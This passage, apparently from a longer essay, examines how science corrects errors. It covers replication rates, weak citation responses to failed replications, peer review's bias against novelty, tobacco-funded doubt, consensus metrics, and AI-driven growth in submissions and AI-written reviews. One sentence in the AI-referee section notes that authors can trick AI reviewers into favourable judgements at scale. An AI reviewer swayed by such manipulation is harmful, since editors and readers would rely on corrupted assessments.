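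Making it easier for outsiders to enter a field may help more. At the NIH, applicants who have never held a major grant have had lower success rates than established ones, but there has been no similar gap between younger and older applicants. Nearly 16% of the newcomers in one count were over 55, so a programme reserved for the young would have excluded them.

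## Replications and the citation of failed findings

Researchers can drop a false claim before its supporters retire, but only if someone tests it and others act on the result. Large replication projects now give rough estimates of how many published claims fail when tested and how long claims go untested. Citation records give some idea of whether researchers cite a claim differently after it fails.

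### How many claims fail

Some of the best evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to measure how far people can trust published social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to economics. Each replication team wrote its plan in advance and sent it to reviewers, including one of the original authors if any agreed.

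The usual standard for a successful replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 55.1% of the claims met it. Some papers had several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The success rate varies widely with the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, which favours the claim because the original result was positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail that test if it is half as large as first reported.

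None of these rates is the share of claims that are true, but a rough calculation gives a range. Suppose a share *t* of the papers make true claims. A replication confirms a true claim as often as its power allows. It confirms a false one about 2.5% of the time by luck, which is half the usual 5% because the result must also point the right way. So:

49.3% = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 2.5%

The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original papers had reported. With that power, *t* is 48%, and about half the papers are wrong. But if the true effects are typically correlations of only 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 would detect such an effect about 65% of the time. Then *t* is about 75%, and only about a quarter of the papers are wrong, although most of the others overstate the size of the effect.

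Some exaggeration is almost inevitable when journals prefer significant results. The original studies had a median sample of 206, and a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study that size can get a significant result only by overestimating it.

In 9.7% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The calculation can't explain this, because chance should produce such a result in no more than 2.5% of papers. Some effects may depend on the time, the place or the people. In other cases, one of the two studies may have had a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

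Researchers can find some errors without collecting new data. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, had teams reproduce 110 papers by rerunning the original analyses on the original data. More than 85% of the claims came out as published. The teams then changed analytical choices on which reasonable people might differ, such as the control variables. After these changes, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, but only 45% did when the teams changed the outcome measure.

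These figures are probably optimistic. All the papers came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and the more experienced teams found fewer robust results. Results were worse in SCORE's older and broader sample. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the programme, reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the results of 74% at least approximately, but only 54% precisely. A successful reproduction is also little evidence that the data are sound, since reanalysing a biased sample will give the same wrong answer.

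### The wait for a test

SCORE began in 2019 and reported in 2026, between 8 and 17 years after the papers it tested were published. The average wait was about 12 or 13 years if the papers' dates were spread evenly over that range. These figures overstate the replication lag for any paper that had already been tested elsewhere. Some of the wait also came after the testing, since the joint report was published 13 months after submission.

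Studies of citations after a replication give other lags. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology articles whose findings a large project had retested. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) tracked 228 papers that had failed to replicate. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four well-known psychological effects, three of which appear below.

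| Finding or sample | Original published | Test published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial feedback (a forced smile makes cartoons seem funnier) | 1988 | 2016 | 28 years |
| Ego depletion (using self-control leaves less of it for the next task) | 1998 | 2016 | 18 years |
| SCORE papers | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 years |
| Typical paper in Clark and colleagues | 2007 | 2017 | 10 years |
| Von Hippel's articles | 2008 | 2015 | 7 years |
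| Money priming (reminders of money make people favour free markets) | 2012 | 2014 | 18 months |

Smaller studies had tested some of these ideas earlier, so the longest lags measure the wait for a large test rather than for any test. But the table leaves out every claim still awaiting a test. SCORE listed 1,500 papers as eligible and completed replications for 164. Even in medicine, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies.

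Very little of this time goes into testing. The teams that reproduced the 110 papers worked on them for an average of 13 days. Collecting new data takes longer, but not a decade. Researchers also have no clear incentive to replicate studies. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024) compared citations of 428 economics replications with citations of similar papers that were not replications, and their estimates ranged from a 51% penalty for replications to a benefit.

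A long delay can also make a replication harder to interpret. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today must decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, a choice that would hardly have arisen in 2010. If the replication then fails, nobody can be sure whether the original claim was wrong or the team chose the wrong stimulus.

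There is still a reasonable case for waiting a little before replicating findings. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, so a field that replicated everything immediately would spend much of its effort on claims that hardly anyone uses. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models a field that mostly replicates findings after they have attracted interest, measured by citations. But three years of citations are usually enough to identify the findings that attract interest. This supports a lag of perhaps three or four years, much shorter than most of those in the table.

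### After a replication fails

Ego depletion is a good test of whether scientists respond to failed replications, because the evidence against the original study was strong. That study had 67 participants and reported a very large effect, about two standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Yet the original received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. According to Hardwicke and colleagues, 79% of the citations were favourable before the replication and 77% afterwards.

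The facial feedback study lost more support. Its annual citations fell from 56 to 41 over the same four years, and the share that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%. Even so, most articles that cited it in 2019 did not mention the replication.

Scientists may have good reasons to reject a replication. Across the four effects, Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably. About half of them gave a reason, usually that the two studies differed in some important way. That is at least arguable for ego depletion, because the replication used a modified computer task from a 2014 study instead of the 1998 procedure.

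Other defences pointed to earlier studies that had supported the effect. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) explain that such support can be weaker than it looks because scientists who share methods, data and collaborators tend to confirm one another's results, as Priestley and Lavoisier did when they relied on the same test.

Studies of larger samples also found that failed replications had little effect on citations. Von Hippel estimated that they reduced citations by only 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) started with 204 replicated studies and matched as many as possible with unreplicated papers that had similar yearly citation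 counts. It found no evidence that a negative replication reduced a study's citations.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close significantly after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

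Clark and colleagues later found a clearer decline. They estimated that a paper with a failed replication received 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the 24.1 it would have received otherwise. The decline grew with time.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Clark and colleagues compared failed papers with their own earlier citation trends, while von Hippel compared them with papers that had replicated. Suppose psychologists began to worry about replication around 2012, and then cited all older findings 8% less and the failed ones 14% less. The first method would show a fall of 14%, and the second a fall of about 7%, because 0.86/0.92 is about 0.93. Both estimates could be right, but only the second would separate the effect of failure from a general loss of trust.

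The smaller studies could also easily have missed a modest effect. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method needed about 100 failed papers to detect the initial drop reliably. Von Hippel's sample had only 98 articles, and some of those were successes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's citation counts stopped in 2019, only a year or so after the *Nature* and *Science* replications appeared, so they would have missed most of a decline that grows over time.

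The economics result is harder to dismiss, because Coupé and Reed started with more than 100 negative replications and had at least three years of later citations for each. Economists may respond less to failed replications than psychologists do. Many economics replications are also single papers by one team, which attract less attention than a project with dozens of laboratories.

A larger study may settle some of this. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network that promotes open research methods, maintains a library of over 1,000 replications from many fields. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) uses this library to compare studies that failed to replicate with matched controls. The confirmatory analysis is still under way. In *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, FORRT reports no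 apparent link between a replication's outcome and later citations, but cautions that this comparison is only descriptive, partly because researchers don't choose at random which studies to replicate.

Present evidence suggests that a failed replication reduces a paper's citations by about a seventh at most, and possibly not at all. Even a drop of a seventh is small when the paper's claim has just failed its most serious test.

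Ignorance probably explains some of this. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler describe in *Did you know this study was replicated?* how a researcher who wants to check a finding may have to search the supplementary files of more than 20 large projects. The ego depletion replication adapted its task from the 2014 study, and more than 88% of later articles that cited that study also cited the replication. Only about a fifth of those that cited the far more famous 1998 study did. Specialists seem to have known about the failure, while most people who used the idea more loosely either didn't know about it or didn't mention it. *FLoRA-Notify*, the protocol for a randomised trial, proposes to separate these two explanations by telling some preprint authors about relevant replications.

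### What retraction does

Scientists respond much more strongly to a retraction than to a failed replication. Coupé and Reed cite an estimate that retracted biomedical papers received 65% fewer citations a year than similar papers, and another study found a drop of 69%. Papers on related subjects lost 5% to 10% of their citations.

Retraction has two advantages over a failed replication. The journal withdraws its support for the paper, and the notice normally appears with the paper, so readers are more likely to see it. But journals usually reserve retraction for fraud or major error, and they would be wrong to retract every paper that failed to replicate, since the error may be in the replication.

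Retraction doesn't completely stop an error from spreading either. Coupé and Reed list several studies of retracted papers that researchers kept citing. One of these studies, by Schneider and colleagues in 2020, examined a trial of omega-3 fats that contained falsified data. Researchers were still citing the trial favourably 11 years after its retraction.

The gap between 14% and 65% suggests that much of the weak response to failed replications comes from how science handles them. The Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* similarly argues that funders shouldn't treat the response as fixed, and could publicise replications through scientific societies and change how PubMed presents the original papers.

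### Do citations measure belief?

A scientist can cite a paper without believing it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that authors choose references mainly to persuade readers that their own work is valuable. Citing a famous study of self-control in an introduction may help persuade them whether or not the study's result is true.

There is good evidence that a paper can be cited often even when experts doubt its findings. Before the replications in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, experts bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets were reasonably accurate. Yet the papers they doubted had more citations than those they trusted. People who judged claims for SCORE also did fairly well, with success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods used. Many researchers apparently suspect which findings are weak before anyone tries to replicate them, but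 the published record doesn't reflect their doubts.

Scientists can be just as quiet when they doubt their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements by psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their published findings. Its survey suggests that such doubts are surprisingly common but rarely become public.

Total citations also understate the response to a failed replication, because they count critical and favourable citations alike. Suppose that 12% of the 20.8 yearly citations in Clark and colleagues' estimate acknowledge the failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample. That leaves 18.3 that don't, compared with 24.1 citations a year if the paper had not failed to replicate. If none of those 24.1 would have been critical, uncritical citations have fallen by 24%, while total citations have fallen by 14%.

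Scientists probably change their minds more than their citations show, but error correction requires them to make their doubts public. A student who reads ten papers that cite ego depletion favourably will conclude that the effect is real, even if several of their authors no longer believe in it.

### What happened during the wait

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that, even before anyone had formally tested them, papers that later failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. If waiting removed errors by itself, the weak papers should have had fewer, because researchers would have tried to build on them, failed and moved on. The 80 papers came from prominent journals, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. But *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* found that citations do not predict replicability in either direction, which would still mean that waiting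 did not reduce the influence of weak findings more than that of sound ones.

Some of the delay may have helped indirectly. Psychologists in 1998 did not routinely run one experiment in 23 laboratories, and they began doing so partly because they had come to distrust small studies. But the ego depletion test needed only about 2,000 participants and enough willing colleagues. It did not depend on a new instrument, as the seafloor surveys did.

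*Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* argues that replications soon after publication could reduce the influence of false findings on later research. How much they would help depends on how researchers respond to a failed replication. A false paper that received 24 citations a year for 20 years would receive 480 in all. The table shows how many it would receive if it failed a test after ten years or after one, and if its citations then fell by 14% or 65%.

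| | Citations fall by 14% | Citations fall by 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Test after ten years** | 446 | 324 |
| **Test after one year** | 416 | 184 |

Testing a finding after one year instead of ten would prevent only 30 more citations if researchers kept responding to failed replications as weakly as they seem to now. If they responded as strongly as they do to retractions, that would prevent 122 more, even with the ten-year wait, and both changes together would prevent 262.

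## Peer review, funding and the settling of disputes

Referees and grant panels judge most claims years before anyone tries to replicate them, so they could delay false claims more than true ones. But they can't look up whether a claim is true, and it is much easier to see whether it is familiar.

These two kinds of sorting overlap. Suppose a journal receives 100 familiar claims, of which 60 are true, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which 20 are true. The reviewers test nothing and accept 80% of the familiar claims and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Of the 100 claims they accept, 52 are true, compared with 40 if they had chosen at random. They reject 60% of the false claims and only 35% of the true ones, so even a prejudice against unfamiliar claims can filter out more error than truth. But they also reject 16 of the 20 unfamiliar claims that were true, and those might have changed the field. Reviewers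 who could tell good unfamiliar claims from bad ones would do much better.

### What medical journals turned away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* or *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They counted citations to the rejected manuscripts that other journals eventually published (Bloom 2014, *Peer review and gatekeeping*). Papers that editors had rejected without review received fewer citations than those rejected after review. Low reviewer scores were also associated with fewer citations.

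Some of this agreement may be circular, because a rejected paper often ends up in a less prominent journal, where fewer people see it. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) partly avoids this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that finally published them. The rejected papers received only 40.3% as many citations as that journal's median paper, so the rejections apparently reflected something about the papers themselves.

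The three medical journals did worse with the most successful papers, rejecting all 14 of the most cited manuscripts in the sample, 12 of them without review. But such journals reject nearly everything, and one that accepted 6% of its submissions by lottery would reject all 14 about 42% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show a bias against outstanding work. It does suggest that the editors weren't good at recognising it, since even with a 30% chance of accepting each paper, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been less than 1%.

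The European Association of Science Editors' *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) summarises the study as suggesting that journals that raise the average quality of what they publish may also reject more unconventional work. That is plausible, though a highly cited medical paper can be conventional.

### Marking down the unfamiliar

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, out of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know one another's identities.

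Because the assignment was random, the experiment gives good evidence of how expertise affects scores. Evaluators scored proposals closest to their own research about a point lower than those furthest from it. This counts against the theory that experts favor their own school of thought. Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they see more of a proposal's faults.

Nobody can randomly assign novelty, so the evidence about it is weaker. The researchers measured it by checking whether each pair of a proposal's subject keywords had ever appeared together in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if ten of them are new, about 15% of its combinations are novel. On a linear estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel proposals, a little more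 novelty raised scores.

That estimate comes from 689 scores, which would cover only about 50 proposals at the usual 14 scores each. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that highly novel proposals deserved the penalty because they really are worse on average. However, the evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If novel projects tend either to fail or to succeed spectacularly, they might be expected to divide opinion, so the evaluators may have missed the potential for spectacular success.

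Novel papers also wait longer for recognition. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured whether 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 combined earlier work in new ways. They found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. Novel papers were also less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, although highly novel ones were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) reports that journals take longer to handle more novel papers, so the delay can start before publication.

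Using three years of citations to decide which findings to replicate would miss some of the novel findings, whose influence comes later and which may need testing most.

Journals don't always penalise novelty, though. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, studied submissions to 49 journals, including *Cell*. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and favoured novel papers even more strongly when their references were otherwise conventional. Together with the grant experiment, this suggests that reviewers like a new idea when the rest of the work is familiar, but become wary when most of a project is strange.

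### Has science become more cautious?

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists now have less freedom to pursue radical theories than they once did. In *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2019), he points to three changes:

1. In the nineteenth century, professional scientists replaced gentlemen like Darwin, who needed nobody's approval to choose a project.
2. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for most academic research and asked other scientists to approve projects before the work started.
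3. Research then came to depend more on large teams and expensive equipment, which commit many people to a plan that few of them chose.

If Stanford is right, slow consensus is less useful than it used to be, because a long delay does not produce the rival theories Feyerabend wanted when nobody can get paid to develop them.

The historical evidence that grant funding holds back radical ideas is mixed. Darwin had a private income and still waited about twenty years to publish his theory of natural selection. Botanists neglected Mendel long before grant panels existed, while geneticists took up DNA within eight years in the 1940s and 1950s. Because there are far more scientists now, the number pursuing radical ideas could also have grown even if their share has fallen. If the share fell from one in ten of 1,000 scientists to one in 100 of a million, the number would have risen from 100 to 10,000.

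But those 10,000 may struggle to get attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in fields with many new papers each year, the central works hardly change, and a new paper has trouble getting published, read and cited unless it refers to already famous work. This supports Stanford's conclusion but gives a different cause, which is that a field might become conservative simply by growing.

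The philosopher Cailin O'Connor describes a third way science could become more conservative in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019). In her model, successful laboratories train more of the next generation, and students carry on in their supervisors' style. This selection can favour risky research at first, because a spectacular success wins many jobs. But such a success is hard to repeat, whereas a student can usually continue a safe project that works.

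In a simplified example, safe and risky laboratories both average ten papers. Half of the safe ones have a good line of work that yields 12 papers, and the rest have a poor one that yields 8. If students continue their laboratory's line of work and get jobs in proportion to its papers, 60% of the next generation's safe laboratories will have the good line, and their average will rise to 10.4. Students from a successful risky laboratory must take new risks at the same odds as everyone else, so the risky average stays at ten. Over many generations, the safe laboratories displace the risky ones, even though no reviewer is prejudiced against risk.

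The weakest assumption in O'Connor's model is that a breakthrough leaves students nothing to repeat. Some breakthroughs are techniques, and a student can build a safe career on applying one. Scientists also change their style of research once they have a secure post, as the senior geologists who accepted continental drift early may have done. The model also concerns risk rather than truth. A community of cautious laboratories might make few false claims, or it might keep extending a false theory that reliably yields papers.

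### Reading agreement from citations

If reviewers keep unfamiliar ideas out, a field may look more united than the evidence warrants. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) developed a way to measure how united a field is without asking experts. They mapped the citations among papers on a question and used a computer to find clusters of papers that mostly cite one another. As a consensus forms, the divisions between clusters should weaken.

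Modularity measures the strength of the divisions as the share of citations that stay within a cluster, minus the share expected by chance. In a literature with two equal clusters, half of the citations would stay within their own cluster by chance. If 95% do, modularity is 0.45, and if 55% do, it is 0.05. SOCI 424's *Clusters*, a set of sociology lecture slides, uses 0.5 to illustrate rivalry and 0.05 to illustrate consensus.

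Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describe three paths that a literature can take.

| Path | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Answer a question and quickly move on to new ones that it raises | Climate change |
| Cyclical | Keep returning to the same old question | Smoking in the 1950s |
| Flat | Keep answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field | Vaccines and autism |

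Climate scientists had largely agreed by the early 1990s that humans were causing warming, and their arguments then moved to narrower problems such as the behaviour of clouds, according to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*. When a dispute doesn't narrow in this way, researchers can spend years on a question without learning much, because their critics are not responding to the evidence.

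### How the tobacco industry bought time

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1957 a study group with members from the main American cancer and heart organisations called smoking a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, leading epidemiologists answered the critics in detail in 1959, protesting that science had never had to wait for the last possible piece of evidence before reaching a judgement.

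Cigarette companies had good reason to want that wait. John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded them that funding science would create more doubt than avoiding it, so in 1954 they set up a research committee. The Conversation argues that the industry's papers prolonged the debate in the literature for decades, partly because it is easy to design a study that finds no significant harm. If a study has only a 20% chance of detecting a real danger, a company that pays for ten such studies can expect eight to find nothing, without anyone falsifying data.

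Referees could do little about this, since each paper might be competent on its own terms. The delay also worked against error correction, because the companies were paying to hold back a true claim. If regulators wait for a dispute to end before they act, anyone who can afford to prolong the dispute can delay regulation.

Shwed also found an unexpected rise in divisions in the smoking literature during the 1970s. In his project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, he attributes it to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. In *Robust Science*, Shwed (2015) found that this collaboration with the industry led researchers toward discovering the dangers of passive smoking. So the prolonged research had some value, but it was not a result the companies had meant to fund.

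### Camps or specialties?

Research on safer cigarettes also raises a doubt about the method, since the people doing it may cite each other heavily without disputing that ordinary cigarettes cause cancer. In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) argued more generally that clusters are often specialised subfields rather than rival camps, and that failing to cite a paper need not mean disagreeing with it. They also showed that marking even a small share of citations as hostile can change which clusters the computer finds.

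Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for. They also said that sorting supportive citations from critical ones would require expert judgement, which would bring back the bias they were trying to avoid. That is a fair reason to leave the citations unsorted, but readers still can't tell whether two clusters disagree or just study different things.

Modularity scores also have technical problems. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains that a program searching for the best clusters will usually find some even in a random network. *Comparing Modularity Scores across Different Social Networks* (2026) warns of pitfalls in using the scores to compare levels of consensus, as Shwed and Bearman did.

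Dissenters may not form a cluster. In *Clouding climate science*, Light, Theis and colleagues (2023) found that scientists who reject the consensus on climate change form no coherent network. A low modularity score would correctly indicate a consensus there. But modularity measures agreement at best, not whether the agreed view is correct, so the score would be just as low if the scattered dissenters were right, as the few doctors who still suspected bacteria in 1950 were.

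### Ideas that stay among friends

In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked for a warning sign that an idea is getting more attention than it deserves. They used coauthorship records to estimate the social distance between a paper's authors and the people who cite it.

| | Heart stem cells (2002) | Cancer immunotherapy (2000) |
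|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
| Share received in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Citing authors became more distant over time | No | Yes |

The first paper came from Piero Anversa's group, which claimed that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle. Outside researchers could not replicate the work, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of false data. The immunotherapy research led to a Nobel Prize.

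The team then followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, of which 4,480 had an abrupt fall in citations. Among the 10% of subfields whose ideas had spread least, 22.5% had collapsed in this way by the age of 20 years, compared with 9.1% among the 10% whose ideas had spread most. Funders reacted slowly. Kang and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that papers in more than 80% of collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants afterwards.

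Narrow spread is not a very accurate predictor of which subfields will collapse. If funders had flagged the tenth of subfields with the narrowest spread, more than three-quarters of those flagged would not have collapsed by year 20, and the funders would have missed roughly five in six collapses. A collapse doesn't prove that an idea was wrong, because researchers also leave a subfield when they have answered its questions.

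Narrow spread is an even less reliable sign of premature consensus, because some damaging errors, such as the one about stress, genes and depression, have been cited thousands of times. The index is better at detecting overconfidence in a small group than in a whole field.

Some evidence connects social distance with reliability. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, examined clinical trials from 1,962 systematic reviews. Researchers socially distant from the original team were more likely to challenge its statistically significant results, and trials by socially close teams agreed more with one another. This could mean that outsiders catch errors, or that their patients and treatments differ from the original team's. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) similarly links reliability to community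 structure.

Outside checks of this kind may be getting rarer. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found new ideas spread less beyond their own field than they did four decades ago, partly because papers use more technical language. Outsiders are unlikely to test claims they can't understand.

### Novel, cited or true

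Most of these studies measured novelty, citations or agreement, because nobody knew which of the claims were true. Highly cited papers can fail to replicate, so the editors of the medical journals may have been right to reject some of the 14 highly cited papers they turned down.

Journals could help test whether peer review corrects errors, because they have reviewers' scores for both published and rejected manuscripts. A replication project could test a random sample of each. If high scores predicted successful replications only because familiar claims got higher scores and were more often true, reviewers would be adding little beyond a preference for the familiar. If the scores also predicted which unfamiliar claims replicated, peer review would be doing some of the error correction its defenders credit it with.

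## AI as a producer and checker of findings

Referees already struggled to tell good unfamiliar claims from bad ones, and AI now gives them many more to judge. AI systems can also help by reviewing a paper or rerunning its analysis within hours. Whether errors spread further or get caught sooner depends on whether the number of claims grows faster than the capacity to check them, and on which errors the new checks can find.

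### The growth in submissions

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number took eight years to double, then two to nearly double again. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support requests for the site's staff and moderators.

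On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. October still brought a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, since the total might have been higher without it. But the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

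The cap is also a clear example of an unselective delay, because a careful author's third paper of the month waits as long as a careless author's.

Another arXiv rule, from May 2026, targets bad work more directly by banning authors for one year if a paper contains indisputable signs of unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. CERN Courier reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and reader complaints to find offenders. The rule should remove some careless papers, but a false claim with genuine references would pass.

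AI conferences have grown even faster. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that nearly 26,000 of these became full submissions and that each got at least two human reviews. The organisers needed a committee of more than 28,000 people to write and oversee the reviews, which numbered over 50,000.

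Another large meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). For 2027 it received 55,972, more than in all its previous years combined, according to a table that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media.

AI research was already booming, so AI tools can't explain all of this growth, and the pattern differs in other fields. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI-written text by summer 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but the figures he obtained from conferences and journal editors show a smaller rise in submissions. Many economists may be using AI mostly to write papers they would have written anyway.

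### Papers by formula

Open health databases make formulaic papers easy to produce, because anyone can download the data and look for a link between any two measurements. A database that records 50 habits and 20 diseases has 1,000 possible habit-disease pairs. Even if no habit affected any disease, about 50 pairs would show a statistically significant link by chance.

Barnett and Spick reported a time of 30 minutes per paper. At that rate, one AI agent could work through all 1,000 pairs in three weeks, and its owner could submit the 50 that "worked". Each paper would contain real data and correct arithmetic, so a referee who saw only one would have little reason to suspect the other 999 attempts.

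AI may also change which questions scientists ask. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) found that AI increases the impact of individual scientists while narrowing the range of topics that science covers. When more people work on the same topic, they may notice more of its errors. But if nobody works on a neglected topic, true ideas about it will go unrecognized, as Mendel's did for decades.

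### AI as a referee

At the AAAI conference, an AI system wrote clearly labelled reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked in stages, looking for faults in a paper's argument, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. The system could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

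The organisers surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors.

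Reviewers and senior members were divided about how far AI could replace them. Almost half agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and almost half that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it can't show how many of the reported errors were real. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a simpler AI reviewer.

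In July 2026 an editorial in *Science* described AI in publishing as slower, worse and costlier. The AAAI results are a reasonable reply for individual reviews, since the AI reviews were fast and cheap, and many people found them useful. But the editorial could still be right about publishing as a whole, because a one-dollar review saves an editor little time if AI also doubles submissions and people must still read both the papers and the reviews.

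Authors can also fool AI reviewers into giving favourable judgements. The danger is greater when one system reviews everything, because a trick that works on one paper will probably work on thousands. Human referees are also easy to fool, but they don't all share the same weaknesses.

Even honest authors can make a later AI review less informative by revising their papers with AI feedback before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private comments before submission, and ICLR offered it to authors in September 2026. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports on its earlier use at another conference. Among authors with theoretical results who responded, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% said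 it had prompted them to run new experiments.

If those reports are accurate, the tool removes errors before anyone else has relied on them. However, if an author revises a paper until one AI system finds no more problems, a similar system will probably find few later. The later review would then provide little evidence about faults that both systems miss.

### Rerunning the original analysis

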